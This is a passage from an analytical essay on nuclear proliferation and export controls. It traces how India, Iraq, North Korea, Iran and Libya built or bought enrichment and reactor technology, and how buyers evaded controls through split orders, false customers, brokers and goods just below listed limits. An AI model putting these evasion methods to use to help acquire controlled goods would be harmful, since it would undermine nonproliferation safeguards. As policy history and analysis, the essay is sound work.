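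On balance, the Indian case supports the claim that denial can make an existing programme slower at first and harder to reverse later, but not the stronger claim that denial starts a domestic programme. Denial could have a stronger effect in a country that, unlike India, had planned to rely on imports indefinitely.

### Iraq's return to a wartime method

Iraq began a secret program to enrich uranium at home after Israel bombed and destroyed its French-supplied Osirak reactor in June 1981. No supplier would openly sell Iraq an enrichment plant. Iraqi scientists, led by the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar, put most of their effort into electromagnetic separation, which the United States had used at Oak Ridge during the Second World War.

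The method turns uranium into a beam of charged atoms and bends the beam with a powerful magnet. Heavier atoms curve less than lighter ones. For atoms with the same charge and energy, the radius of the curve is proportional to the square root of the mass, so the paths of uranium-235 and uranium-238 differ in radius by only about 0.6 percent. Collectors at the ends of the two paths catch the isotopes separately.

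Each machine, called a calutron, handles very little uranium and uses a lot of electricity. Oak Ridge needed 1,152 of them. After the war the United States switched to gaseous diffusion, which was cheaper, and published much of the work on calutrons. Suppliers came to regard the method as obsolete. Its magnets, pumps and power supplies also had many other uses, so a single order for them did not look like part of an enrichment plant.

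Iraq designed and made much of the equipment itself but bought some heavy magnet parts and other industrial goods abroad. After about nine years of work, it had operated only eight of the roughly seventy large separators planned for its main plant, at Tarmiya, and had made little more than a kilogram of low-enriched uranium. That was far too little for a weapon, and it would have needed further enrichment.

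Iraq was more successful at hiding the programme. Coalition aircraft bombed Tarmiya in the 1991 war without knowing its purpose. Inspectors did not confirm the use of calutrons until that summer, when they photographed trucks carrying the equipment away from a military site and Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots over their heads.

Iraq considered the old method insufficient and, according to Wood and colleagues, began a separate centrifuge programme in the summer of 1987. The programme floundered until several disaffected German engineers joined. With their help, Iraq built a working, modified version of an old European centrifuge and tested it shortly before the war, less than four years after the programme began. But a test machine is a much smaller achievement than a plant, so the comparison with the old method does not show that centrifuges would have produced a bomb first.

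Iraq's electromagnetic programme could escape notice without anyone breaking a rule, because suppliers were watching for the methods they used themselves and Iraq chose one they had abandoned.

### North Korea's published reactor and home-made centrifuges

North Korea also used a foreign design that was already public. It learned basic reactor operation from the Soviet Union, which supplied a small research reactor in the 1960s. Its own reactor at Yongbyon used the same general design as Britain's Calder Hall, a power station that opened in 1956 and made plutonium for British weapons. Britain had published a great deal about that design.

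The Calder Hall design was old-fashioned by the time North Korea began building its reactor around 1980, but it suited a poor and isolated country. The reactor burns natural uranium, which North Korea mines, and uses graphite to slow neutrons. North Korea therefore needed neither enriched fuel nor heavy water, which had caused India so much trouble.

The reactor started in 1986. Its intended electrical output was only five megawatts, about a tenth of that of one Calder Hall unit, but it could make enough plutonium for roughly one bomb a year. North Korea also began building two much larger reactors of the same type, but it stopped work on them in 1994 under an agreement with the United States and never finished them.

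In 2003 North Korea became the first state to withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Anthony and colleagues describe how it extracted plutonium from spent reactor fuel and, by its own account, made weapons from it. It tested its first device in October 2006, twenty years after the reactor started. Those twenty years overstate the technical difficulty, because the 1994 agreement kept the reactor shut for about eight of them.

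North Korea's centrifuge program came later and began with foreign technology. Wood and colleagues wrote in 2008 that reports had linked North Korea to Khan's network but that no evidence of an enrichment plant had emerged. In November 2010 officials at Yongbyon showed the American scientist Siegfried Hecker a hall that they said contained 2,000 centrifuges.

Hecker could not examine the machines closely, and it remained unclear who had made their parts. Kemp and Joshua Pollack, an arms-control analyst, searched North Korean technical publications, news reports and propaganda for signs that the country's factories could make the difficult parts of a centrifuge. In 2013 they presented their conclusion that North Korea had probably learned to make several critical components by about 2009.

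Pollack and Kemp concluded that if North Korea no longer had to import these parts, sanctions and port seizures could do little to limit its number of centrifuges. Foreign intelligence services would also lose the orders and shipments that helped them estimate that number.

This evidence is limited because a state newspaper has reasons to boast about a factory, and a technical article can show that engineers understand a component without showing that they make it well or in large numbers. But later evidence fits the conclusion. In September 2024, after years of heavy sanctions, North Korean media published photographs of Kim Jong Un walking between long rows of centrifuges. The photographs don't show how well the machines work or whether North Korea still imports special metals, electronics or machine tools for them.

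### Iran's centrifuges

Iran had foreign blueprints from the start but still took nineteen years to test its first complete group of 164 linked centrifuges. Khan's network supplied the first drawings and components in 1987, according to Wood and colleagues, and the test took place in April 2006. Iran had suspended enrichment for just over two of those years during negotiations.

That first machine, the IR-1, was a version of Pakistan's earliest centrifuge, which came from an early European design. It produced little and broke often. Iran responded by making thousands of IR-1s, importing goods when it could and making the rest in its own workshops.

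Iran also worked on better centrifuges. In practice, a centrifuge's output rises roughly with the square of its rotor's speed, and the strength of the rotor material relative to its weight limits that speed. Iran moved from metal rotors in the IR-1 to carbon fibre in the IR-2m and the later IR-6. Analysts usually estimate that an IR-6 has several times the output of an IR-1, so a plant using IR-6s can be correspondingly smaller and easier to hide.

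By June 2025 Iran had installed almost 22,000 centrifuges at three sites, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2025), a research group in Washington. It had taken Iran another nineteen years to go from one working group of machines to a large industry, and it was under sanctions for most of that time. Iran is the clearest example of how far a country can improve a poor design obtained from abroad.

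### What Iran could rebuild

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined the campaign. They were trying to destroy an industry that export controls had failed to prevent. The attacks test how much a home-built programme depends on its buildings and machines, and how much on its people.

That September, the Institute for Science and International Security judged that the strikes had destroyed or disabled all the installed centrifuges. It also judged that they had ended Iran's ability to make centrifuges and uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich. Without this gas, new centrifuges would be of little use. Rauf (2025), in *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*, also describes satellite images of damage to the three main enrichment plants and the centrifuge factory.

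Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, sounded less certain that the programme was finished. About a week after the American strikes, he said Iran could have a few groups of centrifuges enriching uranium within months (Michigan Public, 2025). He pointed out that Iran still had the knowledge and industrial capacity.

These judgements differ less than they seem to, because the institute was assessing a programme with tens of thousands of machines, while Grossi was talking about a few groups of them. A few groups could still matter greatly, because Iran already had uranium enriched to 60 percent, which had been through most of the separation work needed for weapons-grade material. Anonymous sources told The Jerusalem Post that a few hundred surviving IR-6 machines might one day be enough to make material for a weapon in secret.

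Satellite images have shown little rebuilding of the main plants. *Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, found no considerable effort to restore the three sites that the United States had struck. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*, which used images up to November 2025, concluded that Iran did not appear able to enrich uranium in any significant way or to make centrifuges in significant numbers.

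There were also signs of smaller repairs. The Institute for Science and International Security's *New Activity at the Esfahan Nuclear Site* (2026) describes a new roof on one building in an area that Israel's military associated with centrifuge manufacturing. Workers had cleared access through the building next to it, which was still in ruins. A roof can protect new production, but it can also hide salvage work from satellites or keep out the rain.

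Inspectors knew little about what was happening at Iran's bombed enrichment sites. In February 2026 the IAEA reported regular activity there but could not explain it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Iran Seen Carrying Out Activity at Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026). After a second round of airstrikes on the programme in early 2026, the Jerusalem Post's sources said that Iran was operating no centrifuges to enrich uranium and that most of its machines were gone, but that a sizable number had survived deep underground. The sources seem to have had access to Israeli assessments, but outsiders cannot check their claims.

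The biggest unknown is an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared to the IAEA on 12 June 2025. Inspectors had planned to visit it the next day, when the bombing began. In a confidential report of November 2026, the agency wrote that it still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material. Cyprus Mail's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant* (2026), a Reuters story, adds that Iran had not let inspectors return to any of the bombed facilities.

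As of December 2026, outsiders can say with some confidence that Iran has lost its large, declared enrichment industry. They can judge much less well whether it can make a few hundred centrifuges in a workshop that no inspector has seen. Satellite coverage is best at the known sites, so a state rebuilding in secret has good reason to work elsewhere. No new plant has been confirmed, which may be because Iran lacks the capacity, fears another attack, or is hiding the work well.

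### How states replace what they cannot buy

The four programmes followed a similar course. Engineers found the item holding them up, accepted a worse version they could make, produced more of it and then tried to improve it.

The item in short supply kept changing. India learned to build reactors but then lacked heavy water, and once it had heavy water it ran short of uranium. Refusing to license one item may therefore have little effect while a shortage of another is already causing delays, but it may have a large effect years later if the refused item becomes the scarce one.

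Published information made it much easier to accept a worse version of the denied technology. Iraq and North Korea could choose methods that had already worked elsewhere and reproduce old engineering instead of inventing their own.

Scaling up was the hardest step for Iraq and North Korea. Iraq could build a calutron, but after nine years only a small part of its planned plant was running. North Korea never finished its larger reactors. War and diplomacy interrupted both efforts, but there was time for that because scaling up took years. The extra machines also needed more metal, electronics and power, some of which had to come from abroad.

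India and Iran improved their technology most, and both had run it for decades. Engineers who operate their own equipment learn why it fails, which engineers who buy a finished plant may not. This experience also helps a country rebuild after an attack, as Grossi suggested of Iran. Controls imposed later can still restrict particular imports, but they cannot remove what engineers have already learned.

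### Whether 3D printing makes the lists obsolete

All four countries made their substitutes with fairly conventional tools. Matthew Kroenig and Tristan Volpe argued in *3-D Printing the Bomb?* (2015) that 3D printing could make this much easier. A metal 3D printer follows a digital file to build a part in thin layers, often by melting powder with a laser.

Kroenig and Volpe feared that such printers could replace some of the skill of experienced machinists. A supplier could send a design file across a border electronically, leaving customs officers nothing to inspect. A workshop might also need fewer people and less space, which would make it harder to find. If Kroenig and Volpe are right, a control list that names finished components will become less and less effective.

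In *3D Printing* (2015), an article in *Strategic Trade Review*, Grant Christopher also saw a challenge to export controls, one that governments could respond to with rules on the technology itself, including the printers and their materials. Robert Kelley, a former IAEA inspector and American weapons engineer, was more sceptical. In a 2017 paper for the European Union's non-proliferation research network, he concluded that 3D printing offered a state seeking nuclear weapons little that ordinary machine tools did not.

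Printing seems better suited to less demanding parts, and to spares that a programme needs in small numbers, than to centrifuge rotors. A rotor has to stay strong and balanced at very high speed, and printed metal can contain tiny holes and rough surfaces that weaken it. Engineers can correct some of these faults, but often with precision machine tools that the dual-use list already covers. Printing is also slow for long production runs, which is a drawback for a state that plans to make up for poor centrifuges by building thousands of them.

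A printer also could not have supplied the heavy water and uranium that India lacked, or the uranium hexafluoride that Iran lacked. A design file cannot convey the tacit knowledge that Montgomery describes. The sceptics' argument is therefore stronger for now, although printers have improved since they wrote.

No state is publicly known to have enriched uranium using centrifuges with 3D-printed critical parts, so there has been no decisive test. Even if a laboratory printed one good component, that would not show that a weaker country could make a thousand and run them for a year.

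Governments have begun to control the equipment. In September 2024 the United States added certain metal printers to its own export-control list. Licensing offices again have a sale to examine, unless the buyer can make an adequate printer at home or get one from a supplier that does not apply the same rule.

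## Buying around the control lists: Pakistan, Iraq and Iran

Even states that made most of their own nuclear equipment bought some metals, machine tools and electronics abroad. Pakistan, Iraq and Iran depended on such purchases, and their buyers found several ways around export controls. Supplier governments usually wrote a rule against a method only after it had worked.

### The inverter order

In late 1976 the managing director of Emerson Electric Industrial Controls, a small American-owned firm in Swindon, told Britain's state nuclear fuel company about an unusual inquiry. TEAM Industries, a West German consultancy, wanted inverters for an ordnance factory in Rawalpindi, Pakistan. Most inverters control the motors in ordinary equipment such as lifts, but some can also run gas centrifuges. The fuel company, which had bought similar inverters from Emerson, concluded that Pakistan could only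 want these for centrifuges.

No British rule covered inverters, and the order came through West Germany. British officials asked the West German government whether it could stop the sale. About nine months later, it replied that it could not, because a British company, Emerson, was making and exporting the inverters. British government lawyers found no firm legal ground for stopping the sale either, and Emerson sent the first batch in autumn 1977. Ministry of Defence analysts then estimated that each inverter could run 1,000 centrifuges, and that the whole order could support a plant making material for at least ten weapons a year.

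Stewart emphasises the lack of a forum for discussing dual-use goods, but this explains the events of 1978 better than those of 1977. The Nuclear Suppliers Group still met in April and September 1977, although it had never seriously discussed such goods. The first batch was exported mainly because British law had a gap and West Germany was slow to reply.

Pakistan soon asked Emerson about buying more inverters. In March 1978 Britain told the United States about this second inquiry, which had come early enough for ministers to change the export rules. In a State Department memorandum recording the exchange, *UK Inquiry on Exports of Inverters to Pakistan*, Locke (1978) thought that inverters might fall within the spirit of the trigger list, if not its letter.

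Frank Allaun, a Labour member of Parliament, began asking about the sales that summer. Tony Benn, the energy secretary, told him that equipment specially designed for centrifuges had since come under control (Hansard's *HC Deb 21 July 1978 vol 954 cc454-5W* (1978)). But a maker could still argue that its inverters had many uses and so were not specially designed for centrifuges. A news report summarised in *Page 130 from FCO 372113* (2023), in an online archive of Foreign Office papers, said that Emerson had a £1.25 million contract for 12 large inverters and refused to give it up.

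Officials argued about a national control that autumn. A paper on Emerson's position, summarised in *Pages 125-129 from FCO 372113* (2023), pointed out that Pakistan already had similar inverters and engineers trained to maintain them, that it could probably buy more inverters elsewhere, and that cancelling the contract would cost British jobs. A letter summarised in *Page 159 from FCO 372113* (2023) objected that under a control officials would have to investigate the end use of many harmless orders, and that refusing this order might only delay Pakistan.

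The Foreign Office accepted that delay might be the best it could achieve. But a note summarised in *Page 86 from FCO 372113* (2023) argued that Pakistan would need much longer to learn to make inverters than to buy them. Edmund Dell, the trade secretary, gave way because he saw no other practical way to stop the export. He assumed that Britain would in future refuse licences only for inverters that could run centrifuges and were likely to be used for that.

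The control took effect on 9 November 1978, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 11 July 1979 vol 970 c200W* (1979). Allaun claimed in the same exchange that a third of the order had reached Pakistan before the government stopped it. The minister who replied neither confirmed nor denied this.

### Closing off other suppliers

If Britain had acted alone, Pakistan could have taken the order to one of Emerson's competitors, so British officials approached other governments one by one. They started with the five countries they believed made suitable inverters: the United States, West Germany, the Netherlands, France and Switzerland. They then approached six more that they thought could make them, but not a larger group of possible makers that included the Soviet Union, China, Israel and Brazil.

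According to Stewart, Britain did not use the Nuclear Suppliers Group because officials feared that the Soviet Union, a member, would exploit the issue to draw Pakistan closer, and because France preferred informal contacts.

Most governments replied encouragingly, but agreement in principle did not always stop sales. The National Security Archive (2011) describes a West German diplomat who assured the Americans that his country's controls were more than adequate. Yet Pakistan had already bought a lot of dual-use equipment in West Germany. Swedish officials worried about how to control goods that were not on any agreed list.

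The United States joined the campaign in November 1978 and had sent about 300 diplomatic protests over sales to Pakistan by August 1981. Richard Williamson, an official at the US arms-control agency, reviewed the protests that month and judged them relatively successful against the enrichment programme. West Germany stopped exporting inverters only after a series of protests. Williamson's agency had helped write the protests, which gave him some reason to judge them favourably. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had been more pessimistic in December 1978, when it warned that Pakistan might still get the main centrifuge parts it lacked.

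### What the order revealed

The inverter order was more useful as intelligence than as a chance to deny Pakistan equipment. Until then, British officials had mainly watched Pakistan's attempt to buy a reprocessing plant from France. They learned from the order that Pakistan was also trying to enrich uranium, and more evidence soon followed. In January 1977 a British employee of Urenco, the British, Dutch and West German enrichment company, reported that Pakistan had asked for ten kilograms of uranium hexafluoride. A Swiss firm had also sold Pakistan many valves that could withstand the gas.

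American officials were slower to see the danger. A British diplomat mentioned the order to an American official over dinner in October 1977, yet Locke wrote five months later that the United States had no information about any centrifuge work in Pakistan. In September 1978 the State Department was preparing to tell Congress that Pakistan faced "enormous" problems in developing the technology, although by Stewart's account Pakistan had working centrifuges that year.

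The discovery also involved luck. Emerson had supplied Britain's own nuclear industry, so its managing director could guess what the inverters were for. A firm that sold only to paper mills might have filled the order without telling anyone.

### Iraq's shopping in the 1980s

Iraq bought on a larger scale while the Nuclear Suppliers Group was not meeting. After the 1991 war, IAEA inspectors found about 100 tonnes of maraging steel, a very strong steel used for centrifuge rotors. They had it melted down with ordinary steel to make it useless for rotors.

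Iraq also bought a supplier. In 1987 Iraqi-controlled companies took over Matrix Churchill, a machine-tool maker in Coventry, which then sold computer-controlled lathes to Iraq under British government licences. Prosecutors later charged three executives with misleading the licensing office about what the lathes were for. The trial collapsed in November 1992 after Alan Clark, a former trade minister, gave evidence that undermined the charge. A longer control list would not have stopped these exports, because the lathes already needed licences and officials granted them.

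The lack of a common list better explains the steel and many other Iraqi purchases. The 1992 dual-use list covers maraging steel, precision machine tools and inverters (listed as "frequency changers"). After it took effect, a firm in any member country needed a licence to fill an order like the one Emerson had legally filled in 1977. A buyer then had to deceive the licensing office, find a seller willing to break the law, or go to a country outside the group.

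Pakistan could turn to China, which had not yet joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1978, when the State Department was deciding which governments to approach about Pakistan, it wrote that it did not believe China would help Pakistan get a bomb. In 1996, American officials disclosed that a Chinese state company had sold about 5,000 ring magnets, a centrifuge component, to A. Q. Khan's laboratory for only about $70,000. The United States decided against sanctions after China promised not to help nuclear facilities that were not under safeguards.

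### Parts instead of finished machines

Pakistan had little chance of openly buying a complete centrifuge, so it ordered parts from different companies. From 1976 a Dutch maker of vehicle transmissions sold it more than 6,000 steel tubes for rotors. Dutch officials discouraged the sale, but the tubes needed no licence and the company delivered them.

American protests later blocked rotors from Switzerland and bellows from France. Bellows are flexible joints that connect the sections of a long rotor. According to Williamson's review, 1,000 bellows had reached Pakistan before France stopped the sales.

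Splitting an order makes each purchase look less suspicious, since no seller sees the whole machine. But the buyer has to place more orders, and any seller may recognise what its part is for. The buyer also has to make the parts work together. Williamson wrote that one aim of the protests was to exploit Pakistan's weakness in engineering by forcing it to make items itself instead of ordering them to specification from more advanced countries.

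Iran also obtained 2,000 centrifuge components and some partly assembled units, according to the trade journal NEI Magazine, which cites an IAEA report of November 2003. It bought metals, vacuum pumps and machine tools, many of them from Germany and Switzerland, and some suppliers apparently trained Iranians to use the equipment. These purchases were made between 1985 and 1997, so some may have come after the dual-use list was introduced. Because the magazine does not date each purchase, it is hard to tell how much difference the list made.

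Suppliers had begun working on controls for parts before 1992. In 1981 Britain proposed that the Zangger Committee add centrifuge components to its trigger list. That list could cover a finished rotor but not the metal used to make it, because the metal also had ordinary uses. Stewart calls the resulting measures limited. The dual-use list later covered some of the materials and machines for making parts, which is one reason buyers also looked for goods just outside it.

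### Goods just below a listed specification

Britain's 1978 rule applied only to inverters within a certain frequency range, and the dual-use list sets similar limits for the strength of metals and the precision of machine tools. A buyer can therefore avoid needing a licence by ordering something slightly less capable, if the programme can make do with it.

The panel of experts that monitored United Nations sanctions on Iran from 2010 until the 2015 nuclear deal took effect reported that Iran was seeking goods just below the control limits as well as listed goods. Governments can lower a limit, but doing so brings more harmless trade under control, and buyers can then seek goods just below the new limit.

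The group responded in 2004 by adopting a catch-all control. Germany had already used a European rule of this kind against North Korea. In 2003 a small German firm, Optronic, planned to export 22 tonnes of aluminium tubes, which it said were for an aircraft company in China. German officials suspected that North Korea wanted them for centrifuges and told the firm it needed a licence to ship them. Optronic shipped them anyway. The German authorities had the tubes unloaded in Egypt, and a Stuttgart court convicted the firm's owner the next year.

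The rule worked because German officials already suspected who the real customer was. They could not have picked out the tubes by inspecting them, since aluminium tubes have many uses. Governments rarely publish their refusals, so it is hard to judge how often catch-all controls succeed.

### False customers

Once an item needs a licence, a buyer can invent an acceptable customer. Iraq used trading companies in Europe to do this. In March 1990, British customs officers at Heathrow seized 40 capacitors, electrical devices suitable for nuclear detonators, that the London company Euromac was sending to Iraq. The American manufacturer had reported Euromac's inquiry in 1988, and investigators had posed as its staff. A jury convicted two people in 1991, but the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions in 1994.

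A case from 2003 shows how a buyer can combine a false customer with a third country. Asher Karni, a businessman in Cape Town, ordered 200 triggered spark gaps from an American manufacturer through a company in New Jersey. Hospitals use these high-speed switches in machines that break up kidney stones, but the switches can also trigger a nuclear weapon. Karni said that they were for a hospital in Soweto, though a hospital would normally need only a few.

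An informant in South Africa alerted the American authorities. The manufacturer disabled the first 66 switches before sending them, and investigators followed the shipment through South Africa to Pakistan. Karni pleaded guilty, and in 2005 a court in Washington sentenced him to three years in prison. It took an informant to expose the scheme, even though the goods passed through South Africa, a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group since 1995.

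### Brokers in China

The best-documented purchases for Iran's enrichment plants were of pressure transducers, which measure gas pressure in a centrifuge plant and have many industrial uses. The purchases went through China, which had joined the group in 2004. The transducers came from MKS Instruments, a Massachusetts company that needed American licences to send them to China.

According to US prosecutors, employees at MKS's Shanghai subsidiary obtained licences in the names of businesses that were not the real customers. Sihai Cheng, a Chinese broker, then supplied more than 1,000 of the transducers to an Iranian company that worked for the nuclear programme. Official photographs of Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz showed instruments of the same make. A court in Boston sentenced Cheng to nine years in prison in January 2016. Prosecutors did not accuse MKS itself of wrongdoing.

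The control list covered these instruments, and American officials examined the applications, but the information they received about who would use the goods was false. A false customer in China was convincing because so many factories there had a genuine use for such equipment.

In 2012 US prosecutors accused Parviz Khaki, an Iranian, and Zongcheng Yi, a Chinese citizen, of trying to buy 20 tonnes of maraging steel and other American goods for Iran by concealing their destination. The indictment describes attempted purchases and doesn't show how much, if anything, Iran received from other sellers.

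Iran also used routes that did not involve China. In 2013 a court in Hamburg convicted four men of supplying valves for Iran's heavy-water reactor at Arak. They had told the German authorities that the customers were in Turkey and Azerbaijan. German prosecutors said that Iran had received about 90 valves from Germany and more than 850 from India in 2010 and 2011. India was outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so even if the German licensing office had blocked every valve from Germany, Iran would still have received most of the order.

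### Rules on brokers and transit

Export laws were mainly written for companies that send goods out of their own country. A broker can arrange a sale between two other countries without handling the goods, and a container can pass through a port without legally entering the country. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has issued voluntary guidance on both brokering and transit.

UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, went further by requiring every state, including those outside the group, to control exports, transit, transshipment and brokering of goods related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. States must also punish violations. A committee collects reports from governments and helps them improve their laws, but it has no power to penalise a state that does little.

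The United Arab Emirates adopted an export-control law in 2007, and Malaysia followed in 2010. Both had been important transit or manufacturing points for illegal nuclear trade. Still, it is much easier to verify that a country has passed a law than that it regularly inspects goods at its ports. China already had export controls when Cheng was sending transducers to Iran.

Officials could see that Resolution 1540 had not solved the problem. *The Future of the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Hibbs, 2011) reports that participants at a Brussels workshop, attended by officials from 30 of the group's governments, wanted the group to work more closely with the 1540 committee and help governments enforce a common standard. Hibbs describes goods passing through countries, brokers and financiers with no previous involvement in nuclear controls, and a group of the main manufacturers cannot supervise all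 of them.

### Hired specialists

Iraq needed people as well as equipment. At least two of the Germans who helped its centrifuge programme came from MAN Technologie, a company that worked with Urenco. According to NEI Magazine, they provided designs for an early German centrifuge and a nearly complete set of blueprints for an advanced carbon-fibre model. Inspectors later found blueprints in Iraq with the markings of Urenco's German partner. Iraq planned to have 500 of the simpler machines running together by 1996, but the Gulf War ended the programme first.

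A German court convicted one of the specialists, Karl-Heinz Schaab, of treason in 1999. By then Iraq had already used his help, and inspectors had dismantled the programme after the Gulf War.

Iran also seems to have had foreign help with a different part of a weapon. In November 2011 the IAEA reported strong indications that a foreign expert had assisted Iran's work on a system for setting off high explosives. The expert had worked in his own country's nuclear weapons programme. He was in Iran from about 1996 to 2002, officially to help make tiny industrial diamonds, and a licensing office would have had difficulty seeing a problem with that.

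Foreign specialists cannot make up for every weakness in a country's industry and engineering. Libya told the IAEA that its early programme failed to build a working centrifuge despite help from a European expert. Iraq had a larger industrial base and better-trained engineers who could learn from the specialists it hired.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines cover technical help as well as goods, but such help is hard to control because consultants remember much of what they sell. Companies can, however, restrict who sees their designs. After Khan copied centrifuge plans in the Netherlands, the Dutch government tightened security, but Germany did not learn from this in time to stop the leaks to Iraq. Urenco then investigated its own security during the 1990s. According to NEI Magazine, the company found no evidence that its staff had passed on technology, and it sharply limited access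 for consultants and contractors. These measures may have prevented later leaks, but they could not recover the designs Pakistan and Iraq already had.

### When enforcement is inconvenient

Governments sometimes knew about illegal purchases but had reasons not to press the matter. By 1982 American intelligence had detected an increase in Pakistan's secret nuclear buying, according to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*. The Reagan administration sent Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, to confront Pakistan's ruler, General Zia ul-Haq, in private. The United States needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan, and publicity could have endangered American aid to Pakistan.

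Two years later, American agents in Houston arrested Nazir Vaid, a Pakistani who was trying to export 50 krytrons, fast switches that can trigger a nuclear weapon. He pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, and the United States deported him. *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (Burr 2015) reports that one arms-control official suspected the State Department may have influenced the outcome to avoid upsetting Pakistan. This suspicion does not prove interference, but the American government clearly had competing aims, and better control lists or more customs officers would not have removed them.

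### Purchases that nobody detected

The public record contains only purchases that somebody discovered. Many were exposed by a worried manufacturer, an informant or an undercover operation, so the record overrepresents buyers who were careless or unlucky. It also overrepresents American goods, because the United States pursues smugglers abroad and publishes its indictments. Chinese brokers may appear so often partly because of where American investigators were looking.

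Iraq and Iran give some idea of how much outsiders can miss. Western intelligence agencies followed Iraqi buyers around Europe in the 1980s and suspected a centrifuge programme, but they learned its full scope only after inspectors entered Iraq in 1991. Iran obtained foreign centrifuge designs around 1987 but did not tell the IAEA until 2003.

This makes trends hard to interpret. Investigators may find fewer illegal orders because the controls are working, because the state is making more of the equipment itself, or because its buyers have become better at hiding their orders. Inspectors can sometimes tell which by examining the machines and tracing where their parts came from.

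## How successful programmes become suppliers and gain exemptions

A state that has mastered nuclear technology despite the controls can then weaken them for everyone else. Its engineers and officials can sell what they know, as some in Pakistan and North Korea did. Its government can also press suppliers to resume trade and accept a programme they failed to stop, as India's did.

### What the Khan network sold to Libya

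From the 1980s, A. Q. Khan offered centrifuge designs, parts and advice to other governments through a network of businessmen and engineers. The best-documented customer is Libya, which renounced its weapons programme on 19 December 2003 and let inspectors in. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) reconstructs Libya's purchases using the equipment, shipping papers and interviews.

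Khan made his first offer to a senior Libyan official in January 1984. Libya declined because it lacked the people and the industry to use the technology. Talks resumed in 1989, and in January 1991 Libya received some drawings and components. United Nations sanctions held up the rest from 1992, and much of the equipment stayed in storage in Dubai. Iranian scientists later told the agency that they had seen this equipment and received some of it. Because the network had more than one customer, it could redirect goods that sanctions kept from Libya.

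Libya went back to the network in 1995. Two years later it received 20 assembled centrifuges and components for another 200, all of the basic type that Iran also used. In September 2000 it received two centrifuges of a more advanced type and then ordered another 10,000, with the pipes, pumps and motor drives for a complete plant. The network also supplied about two tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, a workshop of precision machine tools and, in late 2001 or early 2002, documents on how to design and make a nuclear weapon.

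Khan's middlemen spread the manufacturing among firms and individuals in thirteen countries. A Malaysian engineering company that made thousands of centrifuge parts said it had thought they were for the oil and gas industry. Pakistan, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates were outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but eight of the thirteen countries, including Germany, Japan and South Africa, belonged to it.

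### Why Libya never had a working plant

Libya took about three years to get one of its basic centrifuges running. In late 2000 it began installing linked groups of 9, 19 and 64 machines, but it had finished none of them by April 2002, when it moved the equipment for security reasons. Parts for the advanced machines began to arrive in large quantities in December 2002, but they did not include the rotors, the hardest part to make. According to NEI Magazine, inspectors who examined the advanced parts and the workshop equipment in January 2004 found all of it still in boxes.

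Libya also could not make its own uranium hexafluoride gas. It owned more than 2,000 tonnes of uranium concentrate from Niger, but the small processing plant it had bought from a Japanese company in 1986 could not produce the gas, and Libya never ran the plant. Two tonnes of the gas made from natural uranium would hold less than 10 kilograms of uranium-235, well short of the 25 kilograms that the IAEA uses as its yardstick for one weapon.

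Libya's failure supports Montgomery's argument that buying foreign technology is a poor substitute for an organisation that can solve its own problems. But Libya might have done better with the missing rotors and another decade of work. It gave up only a year after the main deliveries began, while Iran needed nineteen years to get from similar drawings to its first full group of linked centrifuges.

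Parts of the history depend heavily on what Libya chose to tell inspectors. Libya first said its dealings with Khan began in 1995, about a decade after they actually did, as the Arms Control Association's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History* points out. The IAEA learned of the earlier contacts from members of the network. Libya had few documents from those years, so the agency could not confirm many of its statements and could conclude only that nothing contradicted them.

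### Iran, North Korea and the network's exposure

Much less is known about what North Korea received. NEI Magazine cites a CIA report that the network sent the country uranium hexafluoride, centrifuges and perhaps warhead designs in the late 1990s, much like what Libya received. Khan reportedly admitted to supplying centrifuge designs, a few assembled machines and a list of what to buy to make thousands more. In 2004, China still doubted that North Korea had an enrichment programme.

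Iran, North Korea and Libya therefore started from similar technology, but only Iran and North Korea built enrichment plants. Both already had engineers and factories that could copy a design and correct its faults. The network probably gave the most help to states that were already closest to managing alone, so it deserves less of the blame for the results.

The network collapsed within about eighteen months. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed the enrichment site at Natanz, and in August 2003 Iran told the IAEA that it had obtained centrifuge drawings through a foreign intermediary. In October 2003 German and Italian authorities, acting on American and British intelligence, diverted a German-owned ship, the BBC China, to an Italian port and removed centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya, which was already negotiating with Britain and the United States, renounced its programme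 two months later. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004, and the president pardoned him the next day.

Intelligence work and an opposition group exposed the sales nearly twenty years after Khan's first offer to Libya. Closing the network did not recover everything it had sold. The IAEA found that the network's members held centrifuge and weapon designs as computer files. These are easy to copy, and nobody can be sure how many copies exist.

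The Nuclear Suppliers Group responded by rewriting its rules on enrichment and reprocessing technology. Hibbs (2011), in *New Global Rules for Sensitive Nuclear Trade*, writes that President George W. Bush wanted to ban sales to any country that did not already have the technology. Almost every other member objected, and the United States dropped the idea in 2008. In June 2011 the members agreed on conditions for buyers, including membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

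These new conditions would have done little to stop Khan, because they apply to governments that ask permission. Hibbs observes that Khan was selling technology stolen decades earlier from the Netherlands and Germany, and that since 1978 the group's members had almost never willingly sold such technology to a country that lacked it.

### North Korea and Syria's reactor

North Korea also became a supplier, according to American and Israeli intelligence. In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at al-Kibar, in Syria's eastern desert. The following April, American officials told Congress that it had been a nearly finished reactor, of the same type as North Korea's at Yongbyon, and that North Korea had helped Syria build it. They released photographs of the inside. Syria, a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, said it was an ordinary military building, and cleared the site before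 inspectors arrived.

The IAEA concluded in May 2011 that the building was very likely a reactor. North Korea's part in it is less certain, because the public evidence comes mainly from the two governments that wanted the reactor gone. American officials had little confidence that the reactor belonged to a weapons programme, since they had found no plant for separating plutonium.

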